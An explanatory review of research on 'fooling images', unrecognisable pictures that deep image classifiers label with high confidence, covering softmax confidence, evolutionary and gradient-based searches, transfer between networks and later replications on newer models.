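# High-confidence misclassification of unrecognisable images by deep networks

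## What a classifier's confidence is, and what counts as a fooling image

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune reported that a deep neural network trained to name the object in a photograph can label an image as something familiar, such as a lion, with over 99% confidence, even though the image looks to people like static or an abstract pattern. They called such images fooling images. In *SPOOF* (2025), Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the experiments on the same network and two later designs, and fooled all three.

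How surprising this is depends on what the confidence figure measures, so the arithmetic behind it comes first.

### From pixels to a confidence score

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is 196,608, three per pixel. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. For each category, the last layer produces a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative.

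A function named softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For K categories with logits z₁ to z_K, the value for category i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The softmax function takes the exponential of each of the classifier's output scores, which makes them all positive, then divides each result by their total so that they sum to one. The largest of these values is the confidence, which people commonly read as the probability that the predicted label is right.

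If a classifier has only three categories, cat, dog and horse, and its logits for a picture are 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. They sum to about 158.5, so the confidence in "cat" is 148.4 divided by 158.5, or about 0.94. A different picture with logits of -5, -8 and -9 has tiny exponentials in the same proportions, so the confidence in "cat" is again about 0.94. The confidence depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calls this property shift invariance.

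If a high logit stands for strong evidence, the first picture looks much like a cat, and the second looks like none of the three animals, though slightly more like a cat than a dog. Softmax discards that distinction. This reading of the logits is itself loose, because standard training adjusts the weights according to the softmax output alone, which gives the overall level of the logits no fixed meaning. Softmax outputs can still be low. Three equal logits give one third each, and a thousand equal logits give 0.001 each. But a flat output means only that the categories tie. The evidence for them may be weak, or it may be strong, as when a clear photograph shows an animal halfway between two breeds.

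A standard classifier has no "none of these" answer. This is a design choice, and there are simple alternatives. One exercise in Dive into Deep Learning adds a "neither" option, with a score fixed at zero, to a choice between apples and oranges. With the same option added to the animal classifier, the first picture still gets about 0.93 for "cat", but the second gets about 0.99 for "none". Another alternative is to score each category separately with a sigmoid, the function 1 / (1 + exp(-z)), which gives "cat" 0.993 for the first picture and 0.007 for the second. The textbook recommends separate sigmoids where several labels can apply to one image, whereas softmax assumes that every image belongs to exactly one category on the list.

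Neither a sigmoid nor a "none" category would be enough by itself. An image built to have a very high "lion" logit will get a high score from a sigmoid too, and a "none" category has to learn from examples of what belongs in it. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, pointed out that one can always train with an "other" class for the unknowns one has thought of, but that nobody can supply examples of every possible unknown object. They also noted that an image can raise its softmax value for one category by lowering the logits of the rest, which shrinks the denominator. They thought this was probably why many fooling images produced unusually low scores across large groups of categories.

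Adding the same number to every logit leaves the confidence unchanged, but multiplying them all by a number above one raises it. Doubling the first picture's logits to 10, 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 0.94 to 0.997 without changing the ranking. Training tends to push the logits in this direction. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it keeps falling as that probability rises, even after the network has the label right. Dive into Deep Learning shows that in a single-layer model, if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, multiplying those weights by any factor above one lowers the loss further, and this can be repeated without limit. Very high confidence is therefore partly a by-product of training. Only a test on fresh data can show whether a confidence of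 0.94 means that the network is right 94% of the time, and the result holds only for data of that kind.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Most of the experiments use two collections of images, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels each, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 labelled images in August 2014, sorted under 21,841 concepts. The fooling experiments use the part of it that served for an annual competition, and "ImageNet" below means that part. It contains photographs from Flickr and other search engines, in 1,000 categories. Each photograph has one correct label that people assigned by hand, and the organisers chose the categories so that none contains another. The training set has about 1.3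 million pictures, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts the validation and test sets at 50,000 and 100,000.

Softmax assumes that each picture has one label and that the categories don't overlap. Neither collection has a category for pictures that show nothing recognisable.

The training distribution is the kind of data the training examples came from, including how often each sort of example occurs. For MNIST, it is roughly single handwritten digits, centred, in grey on a plain background. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that this distribution does not contain. For an MNIST classifier, examples include a letter of the alphabet, a photograph of a truck and a square of static. Designers commonly assume that test data will come from the same distribution as the training data, and accuracy figures depend on this assumption. Salehi, Mirzaei and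 colleagues (2021) call it the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

On images from the training distribution, a classifier's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet, a 2012 network, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Its median confidence was 86.7% where the label was right and 33.7% where it was wrong (60.3% overall). Confidence is a less reliable guide outside the training distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed a small MNIST classifier random noise that nobody had searched for or adjusted. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, compared with 86% on the real digits it got wrong.

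The number is still a fair way to rank inputs, even though it is a poor probability. In the same experiment, a randomly chosen digit had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper on the same question, likewise found that softmax confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar data with scores of 75% to 99%, depending on the dataset and the network, although in simple low-dimensional cases confidence can keep rising as inputs move away from the data. Those tests used noise and images from other datasets, whereas a fooling image usually comes from a search designed to raise the confidence. A ranking that works on unoptimised inputs may fail on such images.

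Nguyen and colleagues put forward an explanation that turns on the difference between two kinds of model. A discriminative model learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. All the classifiers described so far are of this kind. Its task is to draw boundaries between categories, and every possible image falls on some side of each boundary, including the vast majority that resemble no photograph. A generative model learns how probable images are in the first place, p(x), alone or together with their labels. The two are related by

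p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x).

A system that estimates p(x), the probability of an image, could discount the label given to a very improbable image, such as a square of static. A purely discriminative model does not estimate p(x). Nguyen and colleagues therefore thought that generative models might be harder to fool, but they could not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet. However, Salehi and colleagues report that autoregressive models, a family of generative models that estimate p(x) explicitly, sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

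### Fooling images, perturbed images and unfamiliar photographs

A fooling image is one that people cannot recognise as a member of any category but that a classifier assigns to a category with high confidence. Fooling images are easy to confuse with perturbed images, which are recognisable pictures altered slightly so that a classifier changes their label. Most papers call perturbed images "adversarial examples", and some also use the term for fooling images.

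Bendale and Boult give examples of three different cases. In the first, nearly invisible changes to a photograph of a hammerhead shark led a network to label it "scuba diver". A person still sees the shark, and the correct label is on the network's list. In the second, a network labelled an unaltered photograph of rocks "baseball". The correct label was missing from its list, and *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) describes such mislabelling as what normally happens to unknown objects in a closed-set system. In the third, Bendale and Boult's fooling images for "baseball" and "hammerhead" are artificial patterns built to raise the score for one label, and people find no object in them to name.

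A network without a "none of these" answer has to give every image some label, so a wrong label alone is unsurprising. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017), for instance, shows plain regular and irregular patterns that a softmax network labelled "coral reef", "coil", "velvet" and "window screen". The high confidence does need explaining, but what counts as high is a convention, and success rates should be interpreted with that in mind. In one of the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the search counted as successful for 65% of the categories even though the median confidence was only 26%, so many of those images received their label with low confidence.

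A perturbed image lies very close to a real photograph, just across a boundary between categories, whereas Nguyen and colleagues describe fooling images as lying far from any training picture, deep inside the region the network assigns to a category. Gupta and colleagues consider fooling images the more severe failure in some respects, because an almost empty picture can still receive a confident label. Bendale and Boult regard perturbed images as the harder problem, because a system that rejects inputs unlike its training data has little basis for rejecting one that is nearly identical to a training picture. These judgements can both be right, because the first concerns what the network has learned and the second concerns how to catch the error.

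"Unrecognisable" is a claim about people, so measurements on a network cannot establish it. Nguyen and colleagues based the claim on their own inspection of the images, without an experiment in which observers tried to name them. They acknowledged that some of the images do resemble the target once the viewer has been told what it is. Their "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and their "baseball" has red stitching on white. A fair test has to specify the task, because people who cannot name an image without prompting might still pick the network's label from a short list.

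### Two precursors

Both of the ideas behind the 2014 work were already in print. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) wanted to see what a single unit inside a network responds to. They looked for the image x that maximises h(x), the unit's activation, among all images of a fixed overall magnitude. Holding the weights fixed, they started from random pixels and repeatedly changed them in the direction that most increased h(x), rescaling the image after each step so that it could not simply grow brighter. They ran this on MNIST digits and on small patches of natural images. For most units, nine different random starting points led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, given how irregular such a function could be. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits them with introducing the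 method, which they named activation maximisation. They used it to understand the units, but the same procedure can make images with very high scores for a category if it is applied to that category's output instead of a hidden unit.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from correctly classified pictures instead. For each picture, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. In one example, assorted photographs, each altered too slightly for the eye to notice, were all classified as "ostrich". Random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified, whereas changes found by the search brought accuracy to zero despite being more than ten times smaller. Many of the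 altered images also fooled other networks with different designs or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then found that networks can make such errors with high confidence. A single, quickly computed alteration made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Research on perturbed images has since become a large field, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still traces it to the 2013 paper.

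Fooling images do not start from a correctly classified picture, so a fragile decision boundary explains them less well than it explains the errors in that work. A reader in 2014 could have attributed those errors to a classifier that behaved well everywhere except in a thin layer around the boundary.

Researchers need evidence on three questions about fooling images: how easily people can find them, what they reveal about the features a network has learned, and what they imply for anyone who trusts a confidence score. A successful search mainly helps with the first. It proves that the images exist and shows how much effort it takes to find them, but it does not estimate how often a camera would capture one by accident. To learn about features, researchers have to change parts of an image and measure the effect on the score, or compare the network with human observers. How useful a score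 is in practice depends on who supplies the inputs, because an intruder at a fingerprint reader will send different images from a photographer with nothing to gain.

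## Searching for fooling images by simulated evolution

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a search guided by a classifier's scores would produce pictures that people could also recognise, but it mostly produced unrecognisable ones.

The search used two trained networks that anyone could download. LeNet classifies MNIST digits and gets 0.94% of the test digits wrong. AlexNet classifies ImageNet photographs, and its first choice is wrong for 42.6% of them. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect local patterns. The search changed only the images and kept the weights of both networks fixed.

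### One champion per category

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of them and retains the copies that score better on fitness. Here the candidates are images, and an image's fitness is the network's confidence that it belongs to a given category. Traditionally, each category would need a separate search, which for ImageNet means a thousand searches. The researchers instead used MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites), which searches for images in all the categories at once.

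Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the algorithm in general terms. Most search methods return the single best solution, whereas MAP-Elites returns a map of good solutions of many different kinds. An engineer might divide robots into cells by height and weight, for example, and keep the fastest robot in each cell. In the fooling experiments the cells are the classifier's categories, and the procedure is as follows:

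1. Generate some random images, score them with the network, and record the best image so far for every category. These are the champions.
2. Pick one champion at random.
3. Copy it and mutate the copy.
4. Run the copy through the network, which returns a confidence for every category at once.
5. Wherever the copy beats the current champion of a category, put it in that champion's place.
6. Go back to step 2.

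In a set of lecture slides, Clune condenses the loop to "Mutate, locate, replace if better, repeat".

Suppose the champions for lion, starfish and baseball have confidences of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.45. The algorithm makes an altered copy of the lion champion, and the network gives the copy 0.28 for lion, 0.15 for starfish and 0.02 for baseball. The copy scores lower than its parent for lion, but it becomes the new starfish champion, and its descendants may score higher still for starfish. The lion champion keeps its place, so the best score in a category never falls.

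Clune calls such a jump between categories goal switching and considers it critical to the method. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) supports this view. Its related algorithm, which evolved images against 14 measures at once, depended on such jumps and did better than a simple search for one objective. However, Nguyen and colleagues state that searching for one category at a time gave them the same results, although they do not show the data. For their purpose, the main advantage of MAP-Elites may have been saving computation.

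The search uses only the network's output scores and needs no access to its weights, unlike gradient ascent on the image, which the same paper also reports.

### Two ways of storing an image

What a search can find depends on how it stores and alters its candidates. Nguyen and colleagues compared two encodings.

The direct encoding stores an image as a list of pixel values. For ImageNet, each pixel has a value for hue, saturation and brightness. Every value starts as a random number between 0 and 255, so the first images are static. Each value then mutates independently, with an initial 10% chance of changing in any one copy. This chance halves every 1,000 generations.

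Halving the mutation rate has a large effect on long runs. At the initial rate, a mutation alters about 19,700 of the 196,608 numbers in an ImageNet image. After 10,000 generations it alters about 19. After 15,000 it alters fewer than one on average, and more than half of the copies are identical to their parents. If the program followed this schedule to the end, a run of 20,000 generations searched very little in its last quarter.

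The CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) encoding stores each image as a small network, separate from the classifier, that computes the picture. The network takes a pixel's x and y position and returns its brightness or, for ImageNet, its colour. Running it once for every pixel produces the whole image. Each node applies a sine, a sigmoid, a bell curve or a linear function to its input. A bell curve applied to x gives the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, which makes the picture symmetrical. A sine applied to y rises and falls repeatedly, which makes horizontal stripes.

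Evolution changes the connections, their weights and the functions at the nodes. The networks start with no hidden nodes and gain them over time, so simple patterns appear before complicated ones. Changing a single weight can shift a whole pattern, whereas a mutation in the direct encoding changes scattered pixels.

If CPPNs could draw only abstract patterns, a search that used them would produce abstract patterns whatever the classifier had learned. To show that CPPNs can also produce recognisable pictures, Nguyen and colleagues turned to Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next batch. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of 9,758 images that users published there between 2008 and about 2016. Users named their images, and in the examples that Nguyen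 and colleagues show, AlexNet's first label is often related to the name, so CPPNs can produce images that both people and AlexNet recognise.

The control proves that such images exist, but not that an automatic search would find them. Earle and colleagues trace the ancestry of an image of a car that users bred on Picbreeder, whose published ancestors include a face, then an eye, then a frog. Someone who wanted a car from the start would have little reason to keep the face. Earle and colleagues also cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target failed to recreate known Picbreeder images, although adding a reward for diversity helped.

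The fooling experiments select images by the network's confidence, so once an image reaches 99.99%, looking more like the object can barely raise its score. The unrecognisable images prove that a high score does not require resemblance, but not whether recognisable images would have scored just as well if the search had found them.

### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images for all ten digits, each classified with at least 99.99% confidence. The CPPN encoding reached that confidence after a few generations. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings. The directly encoded images look like static, and the CPPN images contain strokes and bars but do not look like handwritten digits.

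Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was fooled because its training set was small. With only 60,000 examples, it might have overfitted, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of those examples that do not hold for digits in general. If so, a network trained on 1.3 million varied photographs should be harder to fool. They tested this on AlexNet, averaging its confidence for each image over ten slightly different crops, half of them mirrored, so that an image could not succeed through one chance alignment of its pixels.

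After 20,000 generations with the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 21.59%, although for 45 categories the search had produced images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, and some of its images reached 99.99%. A larger training set had made the search harder with the direct encoding but had not protected the network from images produced with the CPPN encoding.

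AlexNet's median confidence was slightly higher for the CPPN images than for the photographs it labelled correctly (86.7%). A confidence cut-off at 86.7% would reject half of the correctly labelled photographs and still accept at least half of the CPPN images.

### What the images contain

Many of the CPPN images contain some part or property of the object, such as the red stitching of the "baseball" or the grid of buttons that makes up the "remote control". Among the MNIST images, those for 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those for 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows the results of 50 separate runs, in which these patterns recur. The patterns for 3 and 8 resemble each other, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8.

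Nguyen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing features that are typical of a category from discriminative features, which set it apart from other categories. An image needs only discriminative features to raise the network's confidence. If red stitching on white is rare in the other 999 categories, a search can raise the "baseball" score by adding stitching without drawing a ball.

A feature of this kind need not belong to the object. Lehman, Risi and Clune, in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, evolved solid shapes against a later network similar to GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, and scored them from rendered views. Scores rose significantly when they let the background colour evolve along with the shape, but not when they let the lighting evolve. They had expected the background to matter because photographs of fish, for example, usually include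 water, and a network may rely on the blue.

Evolution produced a wide range of designs, which surprised Nguyen and colleagues. Earlier work on perturbed images had found that a change too small to see could switch a network's label, so evolution might have produced almost the same picture for every category. It might also have got stuck at low scores. Within a run, related categories often share a design because their best images descend from common ancestors. One pattern served for three kinds of lizard, and another for three breeds of small, fluffy dog. Other runs arrived at different designs for the same categories, so there are several ways to reach a high score in each. It is unclear how varied a typical run is, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the images in their main gallery to show diversity. Those images also have a mean confidence of 99.12%, well above the median for all categories.

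Many CPPN images repeat one element many times. This could simply be a product of the encoding, since a sine function produces repetition whether or not it raises the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by removing some of the copies by hand and scoring the images again. In many images the confidence fell slightly, which means the extra copies had been adding to it.

They concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of objects. They reasoned that a network that had learned what a whole fox looks like should lower its score for a picture with many pairs of fox ears. Their conclusion goes further than the test supports. The small drops show that repetition helps in the images they edited, but they do not show how common this is across all the images, and a network could represent overall structure and still add up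 evidence from parts. Lehman and colleagues also obtained objects made of several bananas, ice lollies or matchsticks, which they attributed to several copies producing higher confidence.

Other images that become recognisable once the viewer knows the label include a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard, a bagel and a strawberry. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune built on these in a companion project, the Innovation Engine, which combines an evolutionary search for variety with a network that scores the results. According to Lehman and colleagues, the project evolved CPPN images with MAP-Elites, using the 1,000 ImageNet categories as cells and the network's confidence as fitness, and many of the results resembled creative depictions of real objects.

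Nearly the same procedure therefore supplied evidence that networks are easy to fool and that they can guide a creative process. Which description suits a given image depends on what people see in it, and the 2014 paper includes no experiment with observers. According to *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the authors entered a selection of the images in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming that accepted 35.5% of submissions, and the selection was among the 21.3% that received an award. The jury was judging art, and the authors had chosen the images, so the award does not help to decide whether people can name what the images show.

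Lehman and colleagues set a stricter test for their solid shapes, each of which had to score well from six angles. After 2.5 million evaluations, the better of their two long runs had an average confidence above 0.85 in 18.2% of the categories. The 23 people who answered their survey generally ranked the shapes as the network did. The researchers also had five shapes 3D-printed and photographed them. The network still classified the starfish correctly, but its top label for the hammerhead shark was "hammer". A project at the University of Oslo has since applied the same loop to sound, using CPPNs to help generate the sounds and an audio classifier to score them.

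### Dogs and cats

The CPPN search did noticeably worse on AlexNet's categories 157 to 286, which are dogs and cats. ImageNet divides these much more finely than, say, cars. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations, and both may be true.

One possible reason dogs and cats were harder to imitate is that AlexNet saw far more pictures of them in training than of most other things, and so may have overfitted less on them. If this is right, larger datasets should make networks harder to fool.

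The other explanation is that similar classes compete in the softmax. To get a high confidence for "Japanese spaniel", an image has to raise that logit and keep the logit for "Blenheim spaniel" well below it. If ten breeds tie, none of them can get more than 10%, however dog-like the image is. If this explanation is right, a longer and finer list of categories should make a network harder to fool.

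Lehman and colleagues had the same difficulty, with their search often stagnating on specific dog breeds. They added broader cells to the archive, such as one for dogs in general, which they scored by summing the confidences of all the breeds. The search could then find something dog-like first and specialise later. Scores improved, as the softmax explanation would predict, but the reported gain is an average over all categories, so it is weak evidence about dogs in particular.

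### Transfer between networks

If an image exploited accidents of one network's training, a second network should label it differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved CPPN images against each network and ran them through the other.

The twins gave the same top label to 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the MNIST images. According to the supplement's table, they gave the same label with at least 99% confidence each to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images (the running text gives the threshold as 99.99%). Where the labels agreed, the network that had guided the search was the more confident one in 96.6% of cases for ImageNet and 92.2% for MNIST. The images therefore contain features that both twins respond to, but are also partly tuned to the network that guided the search.

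Agreement drops further when the two networks have different designs. AlexNet gave the expected label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave it to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would match 0.1% of the time, so the two networks clearly have something in common. Still, the second network gave a different label to about four in five images, and the paper does not report how confident it was about the rest.

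Nobody had tried to make the images behind these figures transferable. Hitaj, Hitaj and colleagues (2020), in *Capture the Bot*, did try, because they wanted pictures for a CAPTCHA, a test that admits people to a website and keeps programs out. Such pictures have to mislead networks that the designer has never seen. The researchers evolved CPPN images against five of six ImageNet networks at a time and tested the results on the sixth. Across 1,200 images, the sixth network was fooled about 70% of the time, with more than 95% confidence.

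Part of the improvement over the 2014 results probably comes from the choice of networks, since the six included close relatives such as VGG16 and VGG19. The rest presumably comes from the search, which could keep only patterns that fooled five networks at once. In Hitaj and colleagues' tests, the direct encoding failed for some categories, and simple resizing or blurring spoiled the images it did produce, whereas the CPPN images withstood common image processing.

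### Later searches on newer classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues did most of their ImageNet work on AlexNet. They also evolved images against the more accurate GoogLeNet, both alone and in a group of three networks. The group also gave high confidence to many of the images. In 2025 Gupta and colleagues repeated both searches on AlexNet and extended them to ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a 2020 transformer that cuts an image into small square patches and relates the patches to one another.

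They first used the original settings, which averaged 2,000 evaluations per category for the CPPN encoding and 8,000 for the direct encoding. Then they gave each encoding 50,000. The table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

| Network | Encoding | Original settings | 50,000 evaluations per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81% | 99.15% |
| AlexNet | direct | 25.89% | 99.91% |
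| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62% | 81.82% |
| ResNet-50 | direct | 28.67% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48% | 92.41% |
| ViT-B/16 | direct | 95.08% | 99.49% |

On AlexNet, the original settings reproduce the 2014 medians to within about four percentage points. With the larger budget, the direct encoding ends up slightly ahead of the CPPN encoding. The wide gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between static and regular patterns therefore came mostly from how long and how widely they searched. For nearly every category, there were static images that AlexNet labelled with high confidence, but the first search stopped too early to find them.

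Newer networks were not consistently easier or harder to fool. ResNet-50 was the hardest of the three to fool in every setting except the direct encoding at its original budget, where AlexNet's median was slightly lower. ViT-B/16, the newest, was by far the easiest to fool with static, and the direct search succeeded for all 1,000 categories even at the original budget. Gupta and colleagues suggest that high-confidence solutions are especially plentiful in the noisy regions of its input space. However, the comparison included only one network of each type, so it cannot separate the effect of the transformer design from the effect of its training.

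With the larger budget, the directly encoded images for ViT-B/16 reached a mean confidence of 99.13% over all categories. Even if the whole shortfall from 100% were in the 130 dog and cat categories, those would still average about 93%. Having many similar categories can slow the search, but it gave this network hardly any lasting protection.

Gupta and colleagues then removed most of the evolutionary algorithm to see how much of it the search needs. Their method, SPOOF, has no population and no exchange between categories. For each category, it starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one randomly chosen colour channel of one pixel to a random value, and keeps the change only if confidence in the target category rises. After 50,000 such trials per category, the median confidence was 96.85% on AlexNet, 98.02% on ResNet-50 and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, with between about 1% and 4% of the pixels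 altered. Even so, a good many searches failed on the older networks. On AlexNet, the search succeeded for 89% of the categories, and the mean confidence was only 75.42%. Starting from static instead of black made the task harder.

In all these searches, the fitness is a score for a named category. A 2026 study by Earle and colleagues removed that target. They rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing its human users with vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. The models could select any images, and most of the experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers assigned the models many different personalities, 10% to 20% of the published images were busy, uninterpretable, mostly grey patterns. Such patterns were almost absent under other settings.

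Earle and colleagues regard these patterns as something like adversarial attacks, which would mean that the patterns satisfy the models' preferences through features people cannot see. They have not yet tested this, but they propose having a model describe the same image many times to see whether its descriptions agree.

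## Searching for fooling images by following the gradient

Someone who has a network's weights can calculate which changes to an image will raise its score, which is faster than changing the image at random, as an evolutionary search does. Researchers first used this method to produce recognisable pictures of a network's categories. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues used it to make fooling images, and later work has again produced recognisable pictures. A search for a high "lion" score can therefore end in static or in something that looks like a lion, and the reason for the difference affects what one can conclude about the network.

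### The algorithm

Gradient ascent on the image needs a starting image, an objective (the number to raise) and an update rule. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the rule as

X(t+1) = X(t) + γ · ∂a(X(t)) / ∂X(t),

where X(t) is the image after t steps, a is the score and γ is the step size. The last factor is the gradient. It holds one number for each pixel value, which measures how fast the score rises when that value alone increases.

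Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the logit for "cat" is 3x₁ − 2x₂. The gradient is (3, −2). One update from (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1 gives (0.8, 0.3) and raises the logit from 0.5 to 1.8. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so the program recalculates it after every step.

Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, supplies the gradient in one backward pass through the layers. Gradient ascent on the image uses this gradient to change the image while the weights stay fixed. For AlexNet, which takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, one pass gives the best direction for changing all 154,587 values together. SPOOF, the stripped-down random search, has to run the network once to test a change to a single value.

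### Raising a logit or a softmax output

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to ImageNet categories. Their network resembled AlexNet, and its first choice was wrong for 39.7% of the validation photographs. They wanted an image that represents a category as the network scores it, so they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

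S_c is the logit for category c. The second term, the sum of the squared pixel values multiplied by a constant λ, discourages extreme values. The network was trained on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so the researchers started from an image of zeros, which represents that average, and added the average back at the end. The results contain recognisable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several views of the object mixed in one picture.

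They chose the logit because the softmax output also rises when the other logits fall. If the logits for cat, dog and horse are all zero, raising "cat" to 5 gives a confidence of 0.987, and so does lowering the other two to −5. The gradient of the logarithm of the softmax output p_c makes the two routes visible:

∂ log p_c / ∂X = ∂z_c / ∂X − Σ_k p_k · ∂z_k / ∂X.

The first term adds evidence for the target, and the second removes evidence for every category in proportion to its current probability. Simonyan and colleagues also tried this objective and found that it produced less clear pictures.

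Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better-looking pictures from logits, but they were unsure why. A second possible explanation is that softmax is harder to optimise. The gradient of p_c is the expression above multiplied by p_c, so when 1,000 categories tie at the start, it is a thousandth the size of that expression. The three researchers tried an equivalent objective that is generally easier to optimise, and it seemed no better, which counts slightly against this explanation.

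### From class pictures to fooling images

Simonyan and colleagues did not report how confidently their network classified the pictures. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure on AlexNet with the softmax output as the objective and, at first, no penalty on pixel values. They started from the average ImageNet image plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range, and stopped when confidence in the target class reached 99.99%. The search reached this level quickly, and most of the resulting images were unrecognisable.

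They then added constraints, which *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes:

- **Weight decay.** After each step, the program multiplied the image, with the average subtracted, by 0.99. This works like Simonyan and colleagues' penalty, because the slope of a square is proportional to the value itself. A pixel value that the gradient stops pushing fades to about 37% of its strength after 100 steps.
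- **Blurring and removal of faint pixels.** The second version used a weaker decay (0.999), a slight blur after each step, and a rule that set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero.
- **Smaller steps with more blurring.** The decay and the blur act with the same force however small the gradient step is, so smaller steps give the constraints more influence.

The pictures became more recognisable. With weight decay alone, the average confidence was 98.591%. With the smaller steps and stronger blurring, many categories never reached 99%, although some of the pictures were clearer.

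The constrained search had to satisfy the decay and the blur as well as the classifier, so its confidence would be expected to end slightly lower. The fall therefore does not mean that a legible picture must score worse than static. The average is still well above AlexNet's usual confidence on photographs that it labels correctly. The researchers judged legibility by eye, so the gain in legibility is harder to measure than the loss of confidence.

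### Random noise and single steps

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that even this much searching was unnecessary for small images. They used an older term, "rubbish class", for inputs that a person would not put in any of the categories. For MNIST, they generated 10,000 noise images by sampling each pixel independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any category a probability above 0.5. They also tested 1,000 noise images on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

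| Classifier | Data it was trained on | Error rate on noise | Mean confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout network is a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Softmax regression has only one layer and also made errors, so the problem is not confined to deep networks. The RBF network, which responds strongly only near particular points in the space of images, made no errors on the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this difference to the other models' nearly linear behaviour.

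The noise was more extreme than ordinary static. The paper's other tests scale MNIST pixels to between 0 and 1, but about two thirds of the values in a standard normal sample fall outside that range. The error rates therefore partly measure how the classifiers respond to values that no greyscale picture can contain.

The errors on noise were also concentrated in certain categories. When the maxout network trained on MNIST misclassified noise, it labelled 45.3% of those images as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the errors were labelled as frogs, and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or lorries. To get a chosen category, Goodfellow and colleagues generated a noise image and took a single gradient step towards that category. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded every time for frogs and lorries, 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, and 75.3% of the time on average.

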